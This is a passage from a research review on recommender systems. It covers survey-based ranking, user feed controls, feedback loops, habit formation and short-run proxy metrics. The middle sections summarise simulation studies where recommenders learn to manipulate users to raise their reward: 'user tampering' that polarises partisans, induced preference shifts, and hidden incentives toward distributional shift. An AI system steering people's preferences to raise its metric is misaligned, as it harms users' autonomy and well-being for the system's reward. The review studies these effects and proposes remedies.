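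The choice of question depends on what a company wants to predict. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions across 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. A model using only data on users' behaviour and background correctly predicted next-day return for 78.0% of them.

| Answer added to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth your time | 78.0% |
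| How far the video matches your interests | 78.2% |
| How likely you are to return for more posts like this | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. A company that wants retention has a reason to prefer this question, but a user who wishes she could stop may honestly answer "very likely". In a 14-day test, ranking by predicted answers to it cut "not interested" feedback by 2.6% and raised sessions per user by 0.03%. The researchers say a test this short can't establish longer-run value to users.

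### Feeds that people specify themselves

In surveys, people judge what the platform has already chosen. They can also say in advance what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built sliders that let users weight each of 19 basic values from −1 to 1. These are the same values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the software multiplies the ratings by the user's weights and adds up the results. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0. A post about a soup kitchen, rated 5 for caring and 0 for wealth, scores 5. A millionaire's post about his own donations, rated 3 for caring and 4 for wealth, scores 1.

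The researchers tested whether people could see the effect of ranking a feed by values. In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, against 50% for guessing. They were right about 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one.

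These results matter to anyone designing a control, because a control is of little use if nobody can see what it does. But users can recognise a feed without preferring it or benefiting from it. The order of the new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order, which the researchers take as a sign that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. A random shuffle would also have almost no correlation with X's order, so the low correlation alone can't support that claim. The sliders could only rearrange posts that X's algorithm had already picked.

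People may also struggle to say what they want. For instance, someone might ask for a funny feed without considering how much sarcasm she can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "articulation gap" and try to close it with an interview. A language model asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome, offering examples as it goes. The software then uses the resulting description to filter and rank posts from the social network Bluesky.

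In an experiment with 400 people, everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. About half, chosen at random, then had the interview, while the others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the old one. Among people with written guidance, preferences split almost evenly, so the interview seems to have helped beyond giving people a second attempt. The experiment compared the new feed only with the one from each person's first description, not with an ordinary engagement-based feed.

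*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) gave people more direct control and studied how they used it. The system, developed at Princeton University, turns a written request into an editable list of sources, rules for what to include or leave out, and a balance between relevance, recency and popularity. Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all of them academics, built 36 feeds over at least a week. Annotators judged that 70% of a sample of posts were relevant to the user's instructions and that the instructions should have excluded 7%.

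Some participants enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without teaching an algorithm to show them more of the same. This avoids a problem with engagement-based ranking on X, where a reply may mean disagreement. But the work of maintaining a feed discouraged people. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to "continue to be lazy". Four put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile, five made few changes and settled for a decent feed, and six found their first feed disappointing and either gave up or built another.

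Most people on large platforms do even less, and defaults matter far more than controls. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses while its ordinary ranking stays the same. Publishing the share of feed views that a control changed would be a simple check on this.

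Rarely used controls can still help people who never use them, if the platform predicts who would use them, as it predicts survey answers. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict who would dismiss a post with the "X" in its corner, and used the predictions in ranking. Survey answers saying that posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. But controls are easier to abuse than surveys, because anyone can use them at any time. Groups report or block posts together so that fewer people see them, and some platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count.

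### Asking again days or weeks later

All these methods rely on users' answers about a video they have just watched or a feed they have not yet seen. Another proposal, retrospective endorsement, is to rank items by whether people are later glad to have seen them. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a design sketch by the research group Forethought for a recommender that would optimise for what users endorse days or weeks later.

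A platform could try this with the same six steps, showing people a few items from last week's history and asking which they were glad to have seen. The delay gives users time to regret an item or find out whether the recipe worked, but also time to forget. A joke that made a user laugh on Tuesday may have been worth a minute of her day even if she can't remember it by Sunday, so the measure would favour memorable items over ones that were pleasant but forgettable. Some platforms already use a shorter delay and ask about the last session when the next one starts. That misses users who never come back, whose answers might be the most useful.

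Griffith, a former recommender engineer, thinks such a system is technically possible but that advertising-funded companies won't run it as intended. If better-informed, happier users spent less time in the app, someone would have to "balance" their happiness against revenue. His main example is a recommender he built for a job site, where employers paid for good matches and users wanted them too. Even there, his recommendations drew people away from the paid search page and cost the company thousands of dollars a day.

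Griffith's argument concerns changes that make users happier and less active. The tests at Meta and Kuaishou, where satisfaction and engagement rose together, may not count against it, because companies have good reason to launch and publicise changes that raise both. A company could answer Griffith by publishing how many changes it tested in a year that made users happier and less active, and how many of those it kept.

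### What goes wrong when the answers count

Small changes in wording can alter what a survey measures. Participants at the workshop had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, which may explain why one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

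A company can also choose a question's wording to get the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to demote content. The users' answers are real, but the company made the decision before asking. Publishing the questions it tried and rejected would expose this practice.

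Once predicted survey answers affect the ranking, items whose predicted answers are too high fill the top of the feed, just as items with overestimated clicks do. Meta's model is vulnerable to this because its inputs include the main model's predictions of behaviour. If a kind of video gets many likes that people later regret, the survey model may overestimate interest in it until enough new answers correct the error.

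To find the error, a team can compare predicted and actual answers for only the highest-scoring items. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of people will approve of those items and 65% do. The 15-point gap shows how much the ranking favors items the model overrates. The team should also keep one survey question out of training and ask it in every test. If scores rise on a trained question such as "matches my interests" but stay flat on the held-out question, "worth my time", the ranking has raised its survey score without serving users better.

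Even an accurate record of what a user wants doesn't account for other people's interests. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, the tweets people said they wanted contained less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. A value slider lets users turn tolerance down as well as up. Some of Bonsai's users felt a conflict between what they wanted and their concern for others. One felt bad writing rules that create an echo chamber, though ordinary feeds do so anyway. Another wanted to see less of a war or political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it.

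Survey-based ranking sometimes helps people other than the users surveyed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But this benefit depends on users disliking what harms other people. A man who enjoys false rumours about his neighbour may say they are worth his time, and the ranking won't reflect the harm to the neighbour, who isn't surveyed.

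## Tracing how repeated engagement changes users and data

A click or a survey answer describes a user on one day. After a year, the video app may offer a viewer almost nothing but cooking videos, and she may watch them for two hours a night. At least four processes could have caused this, and they require different remedies.

| Process | What changes | In the video app | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
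| Retraining | The system's data | Cookery crowds out travel videos that she likes nearly as much | Show her both equally again and see whether she clicks at her old rates |
| Habit | The pull of the app | She opens it at bedtime without deciding to | Pay her to cut down for a few weeks and see whether her use stays lower afterwards |
| Shift in taste or belief | What she wants or thinks is true | She comes to find travel dull | Give random groups different feeds, then offer everyone the same choice outside the app |
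| Lasting settings | Subscriptions, follows and notifications | She subscribes to thirty cookery channels | Restore the old settings for a random group |

One experiment could separate most of these causes. The team would give two random groups different feeds for two months, then give everyone the same neutral feed and restore the original settings for half of each group. If a difference in viewing between the groups ends as soon as the feeds match, it came from the system's data. If it ends only among people whose settings were restored, it came from the settings. Any remaining difference comes from changes in the people themselves. Opening the app more often would suggest a habit, and choosing different videos from the same selection would suggest a change of taste.

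Users' settings, such as which accounts they follow, are easy to overlook because they stay in place when the ranking is switched off. Milli and colleagues suspected that an algorithm could shape even a chronological feed by influencing whom people follow, and later evidence from X supports this.

The team would also have to track people who quit, because averages change when the audience changes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform where people who get no recommendation leave and new users replace them. In the simulation, one of two groups shrank to 8.9% of users, although it was not underrepresented at the start.

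### A narrower feed with no change in taste

Suppose a user clicks on 12% of the posts she sees about topic B and 10% of those about topic A, and these rates never change. The feed starts with 500 posts on each, which get 60 and 50 clicks. The system then divides the next round's feed in proportion to those clicks, so B gets 60 posts for every 50 about A. In each later round, B's odds (its share divided by A's) grow by the same factor, 12/10 or 1.2. After *n* updates:

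B's share = 1.2ⁿ / (1 + 1.2ⁿ)

The speed depends on how much history the system uses. The last column shows the result of counting all past clicks instead of only the last round's.

| Updates | B's share, using the last round's clicks | B's share, using all past clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 60% |
| 10 | 86% | 63% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% |

After ten updates in the faster version, topic A has fallen from half the feed to a seventh, and the overall click rate has risen only from 11% to 11.7%. B now gets 88% of all clicks. The user still clicks on 12% of the B posts and 10% of the A posts she is shown, but an analyst who looked only at click totals could conclude that she had lost interest in A. If the team reserves a fifth of the feed for an even split between the topics, B's share of the feed settles at about 66%.

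In real catalogues, which have many topics and many users, retraining can broaden what each person consumes. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with data from online retail and music streaming. As people relied more on recommendations, individual consumption could become more varied while total demand often concentrated on popular items. For example, if ten people each buy a different book and a recommender then persuades them all to buy the same bestseller as well, each person has bought two titles instead of one, but the bestseller accounts for half of all sales. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) used a similar model of online shopping and found that the extra variety came mainly from medium and heavy buyers.

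The remedy for a narrowing feed depends on whether tastes are also changing. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item shifts slightly each time she clicks on it or ignores it. Four of their five recommenders soon narrowed the feed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure, while the fifth picked items at random. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed the feed faster than ones that had to learn them. Random exploration, which limits B's share when tastes are fixed, can speed up the drift in interests because it helps the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the system need not show any one item too often.

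### Habits that outlast a payment

Habit has the best experimental evidence of the four processes. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and used an app to record their screen time. The analysis covers 1,933 people and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. A quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. About 60% could set themselves daily time limits, which took effect the next day and were usually hard to override immediately. The bonus tested for habit, since a habit should weaken with less use and stay weaker for a while after the payments stop. The limits tested for self-control problems, since people who always do what they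 planned don't need to restrict themselves.

| Treatment and period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus, while it was paid | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, the next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, the three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Limits, average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

After the bonus payments stopped, about a third of their effect remained for the first three weeks and about a fifth for the next three. Participants weren't paid to use the limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to affect their use in the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

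To combine the two results, the researchers modelled habit as a stock that builds up with use and fades with time:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

ρ ranges from 0 up to 1, and habits fade more slowly when it is higher. Giving in to temptation today therefore also raises demand tomorrow. By the model's estimate, people would use the six apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This reduction is more than twice the effect of the limits because the weaker habit cuts use further.

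Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect, but they did not fully act on what they knew. In the three weeks between hearing about the bonus and being able to earn it, they cut their use by only about five minutes a day, far less than the model predicts for people who plan around their habits. They also underestimated their future use by about 4%. Given these results, Kleinberg and colleagues seem roughly right to assume that users can foresee how much time they will spend.

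The bonus experiment can't fully separate habit from the other processes. Some people may have turned off notifications during the paid weeks, and a feed with less recent data about them may have become less appealing. The researchers measured the use of whole apps, so their 31% estimate doesn't show how much ranking contributed. The participants were volunteers, although reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. The experiment also took place in the first months of the pandemic, before short-video feeds became so widespread.

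Past use can also increase later use because people are learning or investing in something that benefits them, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment. They see harm when habit combines with use that people would not have chosen in advance, and they estimate the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, but had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

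### Why planning ahead can favour changing the user

A short-sighted recommender picks whatever has the highest expected reward now. A forward-looking one tries to maximise a total over many steps:

reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the one after) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, the recommender counts only the immediate reward. Engineers usually build forward-looking recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which sequences of actions bring the most reward. Planning ahead can be useful, for example to recommend a series that a viewer will love despite its slow first episode, or to avoid clickbait that would discourage her from returning. Large platforms have used such long-run rewards.

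But if recommendations can change people, changing them may be the way to get the most clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and the system has 30 posts to show her. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. But if seeing ten right-wing posts first would annoy her so much that she then clicked on 75% of left-wing posts, the ten would get one click and the remaining twenty would get 15, for a total of 16. A recommender that chose each post only for its own chance of a click would never show her the right-wing posts, because she is always less likely to click on them than on left-wing ones.

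Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this idea on five types of simulated user, including one with the click rates above. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum rate of 75%. The software recorded only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, and had no description of anyone's opinions.

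With partisan users, the recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify the user's side, the second quarter mostly to show the opposing side, and the second half to show the user's own side. It did the same with types of user that were not in its training. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to act differently had its choices not affected users' later preferences. The recommender couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

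Tampering earned little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then kept to whichever source had done best. The alternative's random posts must have polarized some users by chance, but it had no strategy for doing so. The result is more worrying in one respect, because repeated training kept arriving at the tampering strategy even though a safer one did almost as well.

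Kasirzadeh and Evans found no simple solution. If a system were rewarded according to an earlier model of what the user liked, it would gain nothing by changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics by herself, the system would keep treating her as someone who wasn't. They instead propose, but did not test, combining several models. Those representing creators or society could plan ahead, while the one representing the user's engagement would optimize only for the short term.

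### Measuring a shift and penalising it

A different remedy is to estimate, before launching a recommender, how it would change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences gradually moved towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. The forward-looking recommender drove nearly all users towards one such set of tastes, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

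Engagement measured against a user's current preferences can be high even if the system has replaced everything she used to like. The researchers therefore also scored the chosen items against her starting preferences and against the preferences she would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
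| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Forward-looking | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Forward-looking, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The forward-looking recommender had the highest engagement but served people worst by both of the other measures. Training it on all three measures prevented the most extreme shifts, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would accept it without outside pressure. A system can also be expected to do well on measures it was trained to raise.

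A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from what simulated users saw and chose. The model ranked the forward-looking recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst of them, giving one a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A team could use such estimates to compare candidates, but should be wary of treating an estimate as proof that a recommender is safe.

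### When short-sighted systems learn to invest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a system rewarded only for the present step can still learn to change its own future data. They call such changes "auto-induced distributional shift". For example, a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users or driving some away until the rest are easier to predict. The researchers call the incentive to influence users in this way "hidden" when it exists but does not affect what a short-sighted system learns.

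One experiment gave learners an action that loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A learner rewarded only for the present should never take it, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations now often learned to take the action, because learners that happened to take it had higher scores later and were copied. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed did best over several weeks may be selecting in a similar way, even if every version is trained only for immediate reward.

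In a toy news recommender, showing users a topic raised their interest in it, and they came back more often if the top article suited them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training increased drift only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak prototype might pass a safety test that a stronger version would fail.

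The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves learners between separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner gives up reward now for a later benefit, another receives that benefit. It worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

### A toy society

Recommendations can also change how people treat each other. Carvalho (2021), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, modelled a small society to study this. Each member either cooperates with neighbours or exploits them, and tends to copy neighbours who are doing better. Anyone connected to an exploiter may ask for a new contact, and the recommender chooses who it will be. Carvalho counts these requests as engagement and measures social good by the final share of cooperators.

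The two goals conflict because satisfied people stop asking for introductions. A recommender that introduces more exploiters gets more requests, at least until everyone has become an exploiter. In networks of 10 to 500 members, recommenders chosen for engagement left few cooperators, except in the 30-member network, where the best engagement maximiser left about half the population cooperating. A seemingly fair rule that matched cooperators with cooperators and exploiters with exploiters did worse than random introductions, perhaps because exploiters no longer had cooperative neighbours to copy.

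Carvalho then let members switch recommenders by copying successful neighbours. When 10% started with a recommender that introduced cooperators and the rest with an engagement maximiser, about 56% ended up using the first recommender. In that mixed society, 47% of members cooperated, compared with 6% when everyone used the engagement maximiser. This is weak evidence that competition is a remedy, because the study used simple rules instead of trained recommenders. The "engagement maximiser" introduced people at random, and the mixed society made nearly six times as many requests as the society that used it alone. Real users also engage for reasons other than being unhappy with their contacts, so engagement need not conflict with social good as directly as it does here.

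### Evidence from real users

These results about forward-looking recommenders all come from simulations whose designers wrote the rules by which users change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where a planner would gain from shifting preferences, and Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their news recommender. The simulations are good evidence about what software can learn if people change in these ways, but they can't show how easily real people change.

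Simulated users may not choose the way real users do. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared 14 common rules for simulating choices with the films that 2,461 people went on to rate over two years. For any recommender, no rule was the best fit for more than about a quarter of people. The best combination of recommender and rule matched at least one real choice in only about 4% of months. Exact matches are hard with nearly 14,000 films, but it is harder to predict how a year of viewing changes someone's taste.

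There is some evidence that real people and feeds change. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that both the recommendations and the films people watched became less varied over time. Retraining, changing tastes or both could explain this. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which seeing a fake news story made people more likely to think it accurate later, so exposure can alter beliefs without any planning by the system. Jiang and colleagues also cite research on Facebook, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw.

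None of this shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change users because doing so raises its metric. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. A platform could look for it by training a second recommender on simulated users with fixed tastes and comparing what the two recommend. Suspicious items would be those that get few clicks, that only the deployed recommender tends to recommend, and that precede a rise in engagement with something else. People would still have to review them, because the slow first episode of a good series would look the same in the data.

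### Judging a changed preference

Suppose a year on the video app leaves one viewer with a love of opera and another with a love of videos about a secret world government. Both enjoy what the app now shows them. Both changes were improvements by the viewers' new preferences, but by their old ones both viewers are wasting their evenings. Judging by new preferences makes any completely successful manipulation count as harmless, while judging by old ones makes any education that changes what people enjoy count as harmful.

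A random feed isn't a neutral standard either. Carroll and colleagues call the preferences it produces "natural", but in their simulation it also shifted users' preferences, towards the opposite region from the other recommenders. They accept that neither of their alternative scores fully captures value. Krueger and colleagues want people to be able to change their minds because of good arguments, so they prefer removing a system's incentive to change preferences over rewarding it for preserving them.

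Calling one viewer's change harmful therefore requires some other standard, such as whether her beliefs are true, whether her health has suffered, or whether she would object if she knew how the change came about. These standards can conflict with each other and with her freedom to choose. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should withhold the dieting videos she asks for, if research shows that such videos make people with eating disorders worse. Withholding them would put her health ahead of her choice. A team should choose its standard before it sees how users have changed, or it will be tempted to call any change it dislikes harmful.

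## Choosing a short-run measure of a long-run goal

A ranking change may take months to affect an outcome, but a product team usually has a few weeks to decide whether to launch it. Even when a test records the long-run goal, it may be too small to detect a change. Suppose 90% of a video app's subscribers stay each month, and a better ranking would raise that to 90.1%. The team needs about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Chou (2026) writes in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that most changes to a subscription service's recommendations affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect.

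Teams can wait, forecast, or build the forecast into the ranking itself.

| Option | What the team does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | Keeps a random group on the old version for months | The answer comes late, and the group misses any improvements |
| Surrogate | Uses early measures to forecast a change's long-run effect | The forecast can fail for a new kind of change |
| Predicted long-run reward | Ranks items by behaviour that tends to precede a good long-run result | Any error in the prediction shapes the feed directly |

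Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day. It also keeps a holdout group that receives none of the tested changes, which lets it measure their combined effect over a longer period. But if that group were happier than other users after a year, the company still wouldn't know which changes had made the others less happy.

### When a surrogate is valid

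Medicine faced this problem first. Doctors testing an AIDS drug can count a patient's CD4 white blood cells long before they know whether the drug prevents deaths. For software, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, set out a simple model that shows when such a substitute works:

effect on the outcome = β × effect on the surrogate + direct effect

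β is the amount by which the outcome rises when something raises the surrogate by one unit. The direct effect is whatever the change does to the outcome by other routes. The surrogate predicts the outcome correctly if the direct effect is zero and β is the same for the new change as for the ones the team learned from.

Suppose the video app's team has found that each extra video finished per week raises six-month retention by half a percentage point. Autoplay adds two finished videos per week, so the team forecasts a gain of one point. But autoplay also keeps people up late, and some cancel because of it, which lowers retention by 1.5 points. Overall, retention falls by half a point. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

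Bibaut and colleagues show that a team can still estimate β from past tests when direct effects exist, as long as those effects are unrelated to the effects on the surrogate. Even then, the forecast covers only the part of the effect that runs through the surrogate, so a forecast based on the number of finished videos would leave out the lost sleep.

### What two correlations leave open

Teams often justify a surrogate in two steps. The metric goes with engagement, engagement goes with the outcome, and so the metric should go with the outcome. If the two known correlations are *a* and *b*, the lowest possible value of the third is:

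*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If both correlations are 0.6, the lowest possible value of the third is 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28, and the highest is 1. The third correlation could therefore be positive or negative, even though the other two are fairly high.

The worst case is easy to build. Suppose videos vary in how engaging and how sensational they are, and the two qualities are unrelated. With every quantity measured in standard deviations:

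clicks = 0.6 × engagement + 0.8 × sensationalism

satisfaction = 0.6 × engagement − 0.8 × sensationalism

Clicks and satisfaction each correlate with engagement at 0.6 but with each other at −0.28, so a team that picked videos by clicks would lower satisfaction.

The third correlation must be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is more than 1.

| Metric and engagement | Engagement and outcome | Lowest possible correlation between metric and outcome |
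|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

Correlations of 0.8 are rare in data about people, so a team should nearly always measure the link between metric and outcome directly. Even a positive link wouldn't prove that raising the metric raises the outcome. In an example from Bibaut and colleagues, people who click more may also buy more, but making items more like clickbait raises clicks and reduces purchases.

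### When the short run misled

The best-documented case concerns the advertisements beside Google's search results. Showing more of them brings in more clicks at first, but people who keep meeting poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Suppose extra advertisements raise clicks by 10%, and users then become 15% less likely to click on any advertisement. Clicks end up at 1.10 × 0.85, or 6.5% below where they started. (These percentages are invented.)

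*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning. For about three months, one random group saw the altered advertisements while another saw the usual ones. Both groups then saw the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. To get results sooner, Google also showed the altered advertisements each day to a newly selected group who normally saw the usual ones. Comparing each day's new group with the long-exposed group on the same day isolated the effect of past exposure.

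Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that, across ten changes to the system, the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on gradually moved their willingness to click towards a new level. Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited.

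The size of such effects varies between products. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82% of advertisements raised time on Facebook by only 6%. Showing untargeted advertisements sharply reduced clicks on them and also reduced long-run engagement. These findings don't contradict Google's result, because time on a site and willingness to click are different measures, and both studies suggest that the quality of advertisements matters. But a company couldn't apply Google's correction for ad load to a social feed.

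Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes a year-long Facebook experiment in which some users received only a few notifications. Their usage dropped at first, but the company's data scientists kept the experiment going because they expected more satisfied users to use Facebook more eventually. Usage slowly recovered, and after a year the people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more. If the data scientists had judged the experiment by its first weeks, they would have turned the notifications back on.

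YouTube's removal of tabloid-style videos followed the same pattern. In all these cases, though, the long-run measure was clicks, revenue or use. They are good evidence that a company can misjudge its own interests from a short test, but much weaker evidence about what is good for its users. Companies also have more reason to publish the cases where restraint helped them.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

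A company that has run hundreds of tests can look back and see which early measures predicted the later results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,098 versions of Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of data on an outcome to forecast the effect on the same outcome at day 63. The forecasts led to the same statistical conclusion as the real 63-day results about 95% of the time. But they identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. Overall agreement can be high when most changes have no detectable effect, so the second figure is a better guide to what a company loses by not waiting. Even 63 days is short for an outcome such as well-being.

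Past experiments can overstate the link between a short-term metric and a long-term one. Random assignment always leaves one group with slightly more enthusiastic users, so clicks and retention are both higher in that group even if the change being tested did nothing. In 96 comparisons at Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues found that the apparent link between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. They estimated how much the two metrics move together by chance and subtracted it, which removed about 63% of the typical error.

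Another way to avoid the trap is to split the users in each old test. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used some of the users to pick the winning version and the rest to measure its gain. They applied this method to 123 Netflix tests and estimated that a rule using a new proxy would have raised the total gain in the company's main long-run metric by 33%. The evidence was borderline, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the change was easy to make and Netflix adopted it.

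A proxy has to track the long-run goal and also respond clearly enough for a test to detect it, and these two qualities often conflict. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine them in one number:

proxy quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / signal)

Alignment is the correlation between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-run goal. Signal is how much true effects on the proxy vary from test to test, and noise is the variance that chance adds within a test. Larger tests have less noise, so the best proxy depends on test size. The table compares two invented proxies, clicks and finished series. In the small test, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.56 for clicks and 8 for finished series.

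| Proxy | Alignment | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Finished series | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google tried the method on 307 past tests of a large recommender. One of their three candidate metrics gave a significant result in 37% of tests but agreed poorly with the long-run goal. Another agreed well but gave a significant result in only 6%. A weighted combination that adapted to each test's size had the highest quality, at 0.30. Under the paper's formula, which assumes bell-curve effects centred on zero, a proxy of that quality points in the same direction as the true long-run effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% figure includes many changes with almost no effect, where a mistake matters little, but a single test judged by this proxy is still weak evidence.

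When a test records both the proxy and the goal, a team can use both. Chou used 15 tests to work out the best mix for a Netflix programme whose goal was plays and whose proxy was clicks. With fewer than about two million people per group, the best decision rule used only clicks. The weight on plays was 48% at five million people per group and about 90% at 25 million.

A larger test doesn't fix a bad proxy. Suppose a change raises clicks slightly but has no effect on plays. A small test will probably miss the rise in clicks, but a huge one will almost certainly detect it, and a team that looks only at clicks will then confidently launch a useless change. In Chou's simulations, the false positive rate of a rule based only on the proxy rose with the size of the test unless the proxy matched the goal perfectly.

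All these methods assume that the next change will resemble past ones. A link between the proxy and the long-run goal learned from tests of new artwork may not hold for changes to autoplay. The link may also weaken once teams start designing changes to raise the proxy, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has built a forecast of users' later behaviour into its ranking. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward Pins for what users do later, without waiting weeks to see who returns. They first looked for behaviour that comes before a lasting return. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they identified the roughly 4% who were active on at least three days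 in each of the next two.

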